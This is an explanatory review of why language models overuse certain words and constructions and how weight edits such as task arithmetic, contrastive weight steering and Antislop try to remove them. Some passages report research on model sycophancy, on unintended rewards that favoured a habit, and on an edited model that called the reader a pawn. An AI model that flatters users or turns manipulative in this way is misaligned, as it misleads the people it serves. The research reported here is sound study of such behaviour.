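# Removing Stylistic Habits from Language Models by Editing Weights, and the Risk of Over-Correction

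## What are stylistic habits in model writing, and where do they come from?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The models behind chat assistants write fluent prose but have stylistic habits, which are words, phrases, punctuation marks or sentence patterns that they use far more often than suits the text. In English, the best-known examples are the verb "delve", the em dash and sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y". In fiction, Paech, Roush and colleagues showed in *Antislop* (2025) that stories by language models repeatedly feature a woman named Elara who speaks in a "voice barely above a whisper".

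Developers and independent researchers try to remove these habits. Some change the instructions a model receives. Others change the model itself, by editing the learned numbers that define it or by shifting the numbers it computes as it writes. Changing the model can cause over-correction, where it avoids a phrase that human writers use normally or gets worse at something unrelated to style, such as arithmetic.

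Models' stylistic habits change as companies update the models. The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles, then compared 1.2 million words of human and machine prose (*How to spot AI writing*, carried by the Hindustan Times). "Delve" had gone and "tapestry" had become rarer, while "significant" and "increasingly" had taken their place. ChatGPT and Claude still used "not X but Y" more than human writers did. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that published studies usually evaluate earlier model generations. The 2024 findings below likewise describe models that companies have since replaced.

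### Measuring a habit

The usual measure is the rate ratio: how often a model uses a pattern, divided by how often human writers use it in the same genre. Suppose human writers use a word 3 times in 100,000 words and a model uses it 60 times in 100,000. The rate ratio is 60 / 3 = 20. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches human writers, and a ratio below 1 means that it uses the pattern less than they do. Paech and colleagues write it as

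$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where $p$ is the pattern and $f$ its frequency. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model and took their human frequencies from a word-frequency database, Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, "shimmered" came out at 2,882 and the name "Elara" at 85,513. The "It's not X, it's Y" construction reached only 6.3 in some models.

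Those ratios depend partly on how rare a feature is in human writing. Human authors almost never name a character Elara, so even a moderate number of Elaras in model writing produces an enormous ratio. A construction with a ratio of 6.3 that human writers also use often may well bother readers more.

The words "in the same genre" matter as well. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted emphatic corrections of the "not X, but Y" family in three Claude models and in human texts of seven genres. In speeches the models produced 33.5 per 10,000 words against 14.9 for human orators, a ratio of 2.2. In informal question-and-answer writing they produced 1.3 against 8.2, a ratio of about 0.2. A single average over both genres would hide an excess in one and a shortage in the other. (The samples were small, the human speeches were old, and neither result survives a strict correction for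 testing seven genres at once. Boggia calls them suggestive.)

A construction's frequency also doesn't show whether each use was justified. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference. They sorted 307 of the models' uses with a decision tree, based on whether the use was wrong, whether the context gave any reason to reject X, and whether rejecting X told the reader something new. A language model applied the tree and the researchers audited its labels. Of these uses, 1.3% were defective, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 45.9% were useful in their context. In the human sample of just 33 uses, 63.6% were useful and 33.3% were unneeded. An edit that eliminated this construction would therefore remove many useful instances along with the unneeded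 ones.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One way of splitting text turns "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", for example. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then draws one token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Lowering one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 0.37, so if a habitual token is much more likely than the alternatives, its logit must fall a lot before another token becomes more likely. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, any probability removed from "Elara" goes to other tokens.

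A model computes its logits using two kinds of numbers. Weights are the learned numbers that define the model, usually billions of them, and they stay fixed while it writes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to the next. An edit to the weights stays in the model for every conversation, whereas someone has to keep applying a shift in the activations for it to last.

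Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example prompts with good answers. Next, preference training uses pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which answers raters like, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Researchers call a model that has been through the stages after pretraining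 instruction-tuned.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small addition to them, the adapter:

$$W' = W + k\,BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The strength $k$ scales the edit, and at $k = 0$ the model is unchanged. Because the adapter is separate, its owner can detach it or run it at half strength.

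### Base models and tuned models

If the habits came directly from the text a model first trained on, the base model should already have them. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the continuations with the 500 words each human author wrote next, counting 66 grammatical and rhetorical features that the linguist Douglas Biber had catalogued.

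OpenAI's GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") 5.3 times as often as human writers, and nouns made from verbs and adjectives 2.1 times as often. It used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as they did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs, whatever the genre.

OpenAI has not released the untuned version of GPT-4o, but Meta released both base and instruction-tuned versions of its Llama 3 models. The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions departed from human style, in several respects in the same direction as GPT-4o. Larger models came no closer to human writing than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell each model's text from human text. One type was roughly 93 to 98% accurate on the tuned models but only about 75%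 accurate on the Llama base models.

That is good evidence that much of the divergence enters after pretraining. It does not show which stage introduces it, because "instruction tuning" includes supervised fine-tuning, preference training and whatever else Meta did between the two releases.

### "Delve" and the case for preference training

Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to narrow down the cause in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*. They searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024, excluding those with an obvious reason, such as "omicron". Of the 50 words that remained, ChatGPT-3.5 also overused 21 when it wrote abstracts. One of these, "delves", had gone from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025)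 estimated from the excess of such words that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had passed through a language model.

Juzek and Ward then examined possible causes. The 21 words were much rarer in preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, which counts against raw training data as the source. They weren't unusually common in any regional variety of English either, contrary to a popular theory that "delve" came from the Nigerian English of the people who rated the answers. To test architecture and algorithms, Juzek and Ward measured per-word entropy with the base and chat versions of Llama 2. Higher entropy means a text is less predictable for the model. Human and ChatGPT abstracts scored almost the same with the base version (1.616 and 1.633), but ChatGPT abstracts scored lower than human ones with the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). The two versions share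 an architecture, so the difference points to fine-tuning or RLHF.

Their direct test of RLHF left its role unresolved. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, people tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because the word was already notorious.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did. The researchers then built 30 pairs of abstracts, alike in content and length,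 in which one version had many of these words and the other had few. They showed the pairs to 400 people from the Global South, where companies often hire people to rate model outputs. In the 4,039 judgements left after exclusions, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

The raters' preference was small, only 2.4 points from an even split. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody had noticed it because it is too slight to see in any one judgement, but that it can become entrenched when training adds up a great many judgements. The experiment supports the claim that raters have this preference, at least in these pairs, but it did not test whether the preference taught Llama to write "nuanced". Quality checks also removed nearly half of the possible ratings, and some other feature of the preferred abstracts may have influenced the raters' choices.

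Reward models seem to have a stronger bias, though toward a different pattern. Peng and colleagues gave five of them pairs of answers that differed only in word order, "not X, but Y" against "Y, not X". When nothing needed correcting, three of the five scored the "not X, but Y" version higher in 68.3 to 76.8% of the pairs that weren't tied. One had a weaker preference for it, and one preferred the reverse order. Training a model with one of those three would reward the habit.

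### Fine-tuning or preference training?

Juzek and Ward called preference training the most plausible contributor because nobody had linked the other differences between the two Llama versions, such as instruction tuning, to word overuse. They left other factors for later study. Later work gives reason to suspect supervised fine-tuning too. Some open projects publish a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after every training stage, so researchers can examine each stage's effect directly.

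- *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 short questions to 105 models to see how often they converge on the same favourite answers. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints, the share of replies that matched the most common answer across all models went from 0.23 in the base model to 0.54 after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning changed little after that. Part of the jump is simply the model learning to answer at all.
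- *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely a model's probability spreads over possible continuations of a story. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version the order flipped, with 14.9% for fine-tuning and 25.6% for DPO.
- Peng and colleagues traced their Mandarin construction through five model families. It became denser from base to fine-tuned model in all five, and denser again after DPO in the two that published a DPO checkpoint. In the preference data of those two, the chosen answers contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% and 26.5% in relative terms.

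Only the last of these concerns a stylistic habit in the strict sense. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in the human reference, so most of the rise took place below the human rate, in models that do not have the habit. The commercial models that do have it used the construction 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, but their checkpoints are not available.

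Tuning can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes per 1,000 words and found 10.62 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 9.09 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Meta's Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49, but the tuned version produced none. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but a comparison of base and tuned models cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning. The counts do show that post-training does not always push a style in one direction. The outcome depends on the developer's training examples and its raters' preferences.

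Peng and colleagues describe an experiment that would settle the cause. Each training run would start from the same fine-tuned model, only the preference pairs containing the construction would change, and the training would be repeated with several random seeds. They have not run this experiment, and their evidence is observational.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI, which could inspect its own training, gives the best-documented causal account of a stylistic habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

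OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look alarming at the time. These figures compare the model only with its predecessors. OpenAI gives no human baseline, so its use of these words can't be compared with people's.

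Mentions of creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy had standing instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

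The instructions alone might explain some of that, but the habit was growing from release to release, so OpenAI suspected the training. The company compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other outputs for the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, although nobody had intended it to favor them. Answers that mention goblins are probably also more playful in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether the reward favored the creatures or the playfulness. Either way, training makes the creature words more likely, because it raises the probability of everything in a well-scored answer.

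That explains the goblins under the Nerdy instructions but not those in other conversations, because the reward applied only in the Nerdy condition. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The company concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, and notes that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a behaviour stays in the condition that produced it.

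A feedback loop then helped make the habit permanent. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Once the reward had made mentions of goblins more common, more of them ended up in those examples, and the next round of fine-tuning reinforced them as ordinary good writing. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. In this account, preference-style rewards and fine-tuning data produced the habit together.

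OpenAI's evidence is stronger than anything an outsider could assemble, because it includes the reward scores themselves. But it is not a controlled experiment, since OpenAI does not report training the same model again without the offending reward. Nobody outside the company can check the figures, either.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures such as goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

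All of these fixes changed rewards, data or prompts. OpenAI reports no direct edit to the weights of a finished model. In GPT-5.5, the instruction masks a tendency the model had already learned in training, and OpenAI published a short command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

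## How can a habit be subtracted from a model's weights?

A developer can also remove a habit from a model after training. They train a copy of the model to show more of the unwanted behaviour, record how much each weight changed, and move the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The edited model takes no more computation to run and needs no special instructions. The edit requires access to the weights, so outsiders can make it to open models such as Llama but not to ChatGPT or Claude.

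### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, set out the basic method. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_+$ the weights after fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour. The difference between them is a weight vector, which Ilharco and colleagues call a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_+ - \theta_0$$

It is a long list of changes, one per weight. Adding $\tau$ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model again. Subtracting it should make the behaviour rarer than it was to begin with:

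$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - k\,\tau$$

Ilharco and colleagues chose the strength $k$ using data they had held out for the purpose.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction on toxic language. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. In samples of 1,000 generated texts, the share that an automatic classifier judged toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles.

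The alternatives did worse. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the toxic comments badly, eliminated toxic output but ruined the model, raising its perplexity above 10 billion. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the direction of the edit must matter.

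Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, it cut average accuracy on eight target tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points, which suggests that moving the weights that far in any direction lowers accuracy.

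### What else a fine-tune learns

A model fine-tuned on toxic comments learns both toxicity and the typical length, topics and grammar of online comments. The task vector contains all of these, so subtracting it pushes the model away from the other traits as well as from toxicity.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) encountered this problem in *Personality Vector*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues that expressed high or low levels of five personality traits, with 10,000 dialogues for each of the ten conditions. They then subtracted each vector from the original model, interviewed each resulting model using a standard personality questionnaire, and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5.

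Subtracting the high-extraversion vector lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35, as intended. Subtracting the low-extraversion vector should have raised the score, but it fell slightly, to 2.75. Sun and colleagues' table shows that subtracting low-trait vectors lowered the scores for all five traits, although they write that the scores rose. The edited models also began giving disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings".

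Sun and colleagues attribute the disclaimers to overlap between the vectors. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.3 across the ten vectors. All ten fine-tunes had taught the model to chat and express feelings, so subtracting any one vector removed some of that ability.

### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, try to remove the shared part before making the edit. Their method, contrastive weight steering, uses two fine-tunes:

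1. Ask the original model simple questions under a system prompt (standing instructions) that requests the behaviour. Ask again under a system prompt that requests the opposite.
2. Delete the system prompts and keep the questions and answers, so that a model trained on them learns to behave this way without instructions.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the answers that show the behaviour, which gives $\theta_+$, and another copy on the opposite answers, which gives $\theta_-$. Fierro and Roger train LoRA adapters for this and choose the amount of training that gives the lowest error on held-out examples.
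4. Subtract one set of weights from the other to get the weight vector, then subtract that vector from the original model:

$$w = \theta_+ - \theta_-, \qquad \theta = \theta_0 - k\,w$$

To target "not X, but Y", someone could ask the model for answers full of the construction, then for answers to the same questions without it.

A model with only two weights shows why the second fine-tune helps. Suppose the weights start at (1.00, 0.50). Fine-tuning for the habit changes them by (0.30, 0.20), to (1.30, 0.70). Fine-tuning for the opposite changes them by (−0.10, 0.20), to (0.90, 0.70). The second weight rose by 0.20 in both copies because both learned something unrelated to the habit, such as the usual length of the training answers. The weight vector is

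$$w = (1.30,\ 0.70) - (0.90,\ 0.70) = (0.40,\ 0)$$

and the shared 0.20 has cancelled. Subtracting $w$ at a strength of 0.75 gives (0.70, 0.50). Subtracting only the change from the habit fine-tune, at a strength of 1, gives (0.70, 0.30). The first weight is the same either way, but without the cancellation the second weight ends up 0.20 below its starting value. The original model never had that extra 0.20, so taking it away damages something that was working.

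In a real model the cancellation is incomplete. If the opposite fine-tune had raised the second weight by only 0.15, $w$ would have been (0.40, 0.05). An error of 0.05 does little harm at a strength of 1, but at a strength of 6 it lowers the second weight by 0.30, more than the uncancelled edit did. Cancellation also can't remove anything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the answers with the habit are also longer, length becomes part of $w$.

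*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) describes another way to remove the shared part. The method finds the directions that several task vectors have in common and splits each vector into a shared component and a unique one. In image generation, adding several whole style vectors could degrade the pictures, but adding only their unique components preserved quality however many styles were mixed. This method needs several related vectors, while the contrastive method needs only one well-matched pair.

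### Results on sycophancy

Fierro and Roger's main test case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared their method, weight steering, with fine-tuning on the desired answers alone and with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes. They built their weight vectors from simple questions and tested the models on sycophancy questions of a different kind. They found activation steering "surprisingly weak" on these. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. It also achieved stronger control before the model's general ability declined.

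Fierro and Roger acknowledge that their tasks were simple and controlled, that they tested one form of weight addition and essentially one approach to activation steering, and that they checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also did little to optimise the method, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what it can do.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested the method independently on Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. For each trait, they used system prompts to provoke the behaviour and collected 1,000 answers, which GPT-4.1 mini scored from 0 to 100. They also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Each cell below gives the trait score, where lower means stronger suppression, followed by the GSM8K accuracy as a percentage.

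| Model and trait | Unedited | Activation steering | Task vector | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 / 77.1 | 53.7 / 76.3 | 32.3 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 77.6 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 / 77.1 | 79.1 / 77.3 | 26.0 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 0.3 |
| Llama, evil | 95.4 / 77.1 | 58.7 / 74.9 | 8.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 77.2 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 / 78.5 | 10.9 / 75.6 | 10.5 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 80.4 |
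| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 / 78.5 | 38.6 / 74.3 | 33.7 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 74.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 / 78.5 | 12.8 / 78.3 | 24.5 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 15.7 |

Contrastive vectors suppressed sycophancy more than activation steering or plain task vectors did in both models, without lowering arithmetic scores. They also suppressed the other two traits the most. But in two of the six combinations of model and trait, they destroyed most or all of the model's ability to do arithmetic, while plain task vectors never lowered arithmetic scores by more than about two points.

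That is surprising, because cancellation is supposed to reduce side effects. The choice of strengths may partly explain it. Perin and colleagues tried adding each contrastive vector at strengths from 1 to 20 and kept the value that made the trait strongest without making the text too incoherent. They then reversed the sign to test suppression. The chosen strengths were 4 to 6 for Llama and 10 to 18 for Qwen, which also amplify any error left over from the cancellation. Choosing the strength by how well it removed the trait might have led to a lower value. The plain task vectors also came from fine-tuning at five times the learning rate, so the two methods' edits were not matched in size.

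High strength alone can't explain the loss of arithmetic ability, though. Qwen kept most of that ability with the hallucination vector at a strength of 18 but lost it with the evil vector at 14. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026), an audit of task-vector subtraction in models that control robots, likewise found that the size of an edit poorly predicted its effect. In one comparison, the largest vector, from a rank-16 adapter, did not suppress its target at all.

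The two collapses would have been easy to miss using only MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that Perin and colleagues also ran. After the evil edit, Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 71.8 to 70.9, while its arithmetic accuracy fell from 78.5% to 15.7%. After the hallucination edit, Llama lost four points on MMLU but could barely solve an arithmetic problem. Fierro and Roger relied on multiple-choice tests to detect side effects, so they may not have caught this kind of damage.

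Perin and colleagues propose their own method, which derives a weight edit from activations without fine-tuning. It scored 14.6 for sycophancy on Llama and 3.1 on Qwen, with arithmetic intact. They had less reason to find the best settings for a competing method, which is another reason not to treat the two collapses as typical. The collapses do show that using a contrastive vector doesn't guarantee a safe edit.

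### Subtracting several vectors at once

A developer who wants to remove one habit usually wants to remove several. Weight vectors seem convenient for this because the developer can add up the vectors for those habits and subtract the total from the model's weights.

Perin and colleagues subtracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, both separately and together. On Llama, arithmetic accuracy stayed at 75.6% or above when they subtracted any one plain task vector. Subtracting all three together cut it to 32.9% and made the edit less effective against hallucination, with the trait score rising from 26.0 to 44.7. Qwen's accuracy was still 74.0% after the same combined subtraction. Contrastive vectors could also be less effective in combination. Subtracting the evil and sycophancy vectors together left Qwen with a sycophancy score of 30.1, compared with 5.8 for the sycophancy vector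 alone.

Overlap could produce this result. In the two-weight example, subtracting three task vectors that each contain the shared 0.20 would lower the second weight by 0.60. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that adding vectors relies on their being approximately orthogonal, or pointing in unrelated directions. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different image tasks were roughly orthogonal, except where the tasks were similar, such as two kinds of digit recognition. A developer would probably learn the vectors for "tapestry", em dashes and "not X, but Y" from the same kind of prose, so those vectors are more likely to overlap, as Sun and colleagues' personality vectors did.

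### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

A weight vector also works on other models fine-tuned from the same original. If a model picks up an unwanted behaviour while being trained for some task, a developer can therefore subtract a vector for that behaviour while keeping the new skill.

Fierro and Roger tested this with a toy dataset of greatest common divisor problems. The user in each example offered an answer, which was always right in the training data and always wrong in the test. A model trained this way can learn to trust the user instead of doing the calculation. Subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced this tendency while preserving the improvement on the task, and worked better than activation steering.

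In their other test, they trained a model never to refuse GSM8K questions, then gave it harmful requests worded like school arithmetic problems. Weight steering restored its refusals, using a vector built only from a narrow set of egregiously harmful questions, but activation steering based on the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised "surprisingly far", so a developer who can still change the training data may not need the vector. Summarising both tests, Fierro and Roger claim only that the method can "partially mitigate" unwanted drift.

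Subtraction could suit a case like the goblins in GPT-5.5. Developers would build a vector for the goblin habit from an earlier checkpoint and subtract it from the finished model's weights. But if the model had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning since that checkpoint, the vector might no longer point in a useful direction.

### Why weight edits and activation steering behave differently

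The difference comes partly from the structure of the models. Each block of a language model receives activations $x$, computes something from them and adds the result back:

$$\text{output} = x + W F(x)$$

A change to the weights $W$ affects only what the block computes. A shift applied after the block acts on the sum of the incoming activations and the block's contribution, so it can't treat them differently. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that weight changes and activation shifts can therefore express different functions, and that training them jointly can outperform either one alone. Plain activation steering is more limited still, because it adds the same vector whatever the text, whereas the effect of a weight change depends on the activations that reach it.

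None of this guarantees that weight edits will work better for a given behaviour. The best support for them outside sycophancy comes from Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*. They tried to make models refuse one category of harmful request without refusing harmless ones, and tuned each method to refuse harmful requests at a similar rate, so that no method could score well by refusing everything. For requests about crime, Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 42.2% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. Activation steering raised these rates to 84.6% and 25.0%, while a contrastive weight vector confined to one family of weight matrices raised them to 86.0% and 15.4%.

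With the weight edit, the model refused fewer harmless prompts than with activation steering, but it still refused about one in seven. With conditional activation steering, which acts only when a classifier flags the prompt, the model refused 81.8% of harmful prompts and just 1.8% of harmless ones. Conditional steering was much less reliable on other models. Llama 3.2 1B refused 48.6% of harmless prompts with it, compared with 10.2% with the weight edit. However, these experiments added a behaviour, and Kasliwal and colleagues did not test removing a writing habit.

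### From sycophancy to style

The method needs only a system prompt that can switch the behaviour on and off. Many models can follow an instruction to use or avoid a construction, so in that respect style should be an easy target. But there are reasons to doubt that the results on sycophancy carry over directly.

Perin and colleagues counted a lower sycophancy score as better all the way to zero. For a stylistic habit, the aim is instead a rate ratio of 1, so an edit that eliminates "not X, but Y" is too strong. Someone editing style would have to count the pattern at several edit strengths in each genre and choose the strength at which the model's rate matches that of human writers.

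The advantage over activation steering may also be smaller for a habit such as the em dash, which is much closer to tone than to content. Fierro and Roger found the advantage mainly in the content of answers, where activation steering struggled.

Several studies come closer to style, though most of them add a style instead of removing one. Sun and colleagues added their personality vectors to Llama at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, and the trait scores correlated with strength at above 0.9. At a strength of 1.0, the model with the low-agreeableness vector wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At 2.0, it called the reader a pawn it would use and discard. Scores on an instruction-following test remained stable across these strengths, so adding a single vector can change tone considerably without obvious harm, though subtraction worked less cleanly, as the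 disclaimers showed.

Sun and colleagues also measured wording directly. They asked models with five added vectors to describe themselves in 300 words, then counted words linked to each trait using LIWC, a text-analysis program. The vectors' strengths correlated at 0.58 with the interview scores but only at 0.18 with the word counts. Randomly dropping half of each vector's entries and rescaling the rest, which reduces interference between vectors, raised the correlations to 0.65 and 0.30. Prompting produced much the same gap (0.83 and 0.29), so the correlations with word counts are probably lower because counts from such short texts are noisier, not because weight vectors control vocabulary less well than attitudes.

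*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) extracts style vectors from contrasting examples and applies them to a model's weights, turning a neutral chat model into an expressive one. Adding one vector for poetic writing and another for pessimism produces a model that is both. These results support the idea that a style can correspond to a single direction. They are weaker evidence about subtraction, because giving a model a poetic voice doesn't require a particular phrase to appear at a target rate.

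It is also hard to extract a vector for style alone, because examples of a style are always about something. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) addresses this problem when training an adapter to identify or imitate styles. It first trains a separate adapter on style-neutral text to find the directions that carry content, then blocks those directions while training the style adapter. The same method might help keep content out of the vector for a habit. For instance, if the training answers with "tapestry" were mostly about culture and history, a plain difference in weights would include those subjects.

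Model merging offers a gentler form of subtraction. Since Reinhart and colleagues found the Llama base models closer to human style than the tuned ones, a developer could keep only part of the difference between the two:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

With $\lambda$ below 1, the model moves back towards its base version and should lose some of its habits. It would also lose some of its ability to follow instructions, because the same difference contains both. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) addresses a similar trade-off in reasoning models, which solve problems well but write at great length. It gives every layer its own $\lambda$, on the grounds that layers do different jobs, to try to shorten the output while retaining the reasoning. But verbosity is a broad trait, and removing a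 single phrase this way would work only if the phrase and the useful skills depended on different layers.

Boggia's adapter for reducing emphatic corrections is the most direct test of removing a well-known habit. At full strength, it made the model use them less often than people do.

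## Can training be aimed at only the offending words?

A weight vector contains everything that differs between two sets of training answers, so subtracting it can change much more than one phrase. Antislop, a system built by Paech and colleagues, makes a narrower change. It finds the points where a model begins to write an overused phrase and trains the model to prefer other tokens there, using a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO).

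Paech and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR 2026 conference. In the abstract, they claim that FTPO achieves a "90% slop reduction" ("slop" is their word for overused phrases) while maintaining or improving results in arithmetic, general knowledge and creative writing. Their tables support the 90% figure for some models and list sizes but not for others.

### Building the list

Antislop takes the stories that a model writes from Reddit prompts and ranks their words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases by rate ratio. It ignores very common words when it counts phrases, so "voice barely above a whisper" is counted as "voice barely whisper".

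The published settings for Gemma 3 12B produce a list of 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases. They reserve 480 of these 2,000 places for items that never occur in the human sample, whose rate ratios would require dividing by zero.

Many models overuse the same words and phrases. In a comparison of 67 models, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7%. The full lists still differ considerably between model families, so Antislop builds a new one for each model. Paech and colleagues recommend that a person review the list before it is used, and warn that it could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles.

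### Going back and choosing again

The simplest way to enforce such a list is token banning, which lowers the logit of a phrase's first token so far that the model never picks it. This also blocks words that aren't on the list. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning "catatonic" also bans every other word that begins with that token.

The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

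$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

The ban strength $s$ runs from 0, which allows the phrase freely, to 1, which in effect forbids it. A filter called min-p then discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This prevents the sampler from replacing a listed phrase with nonsense.

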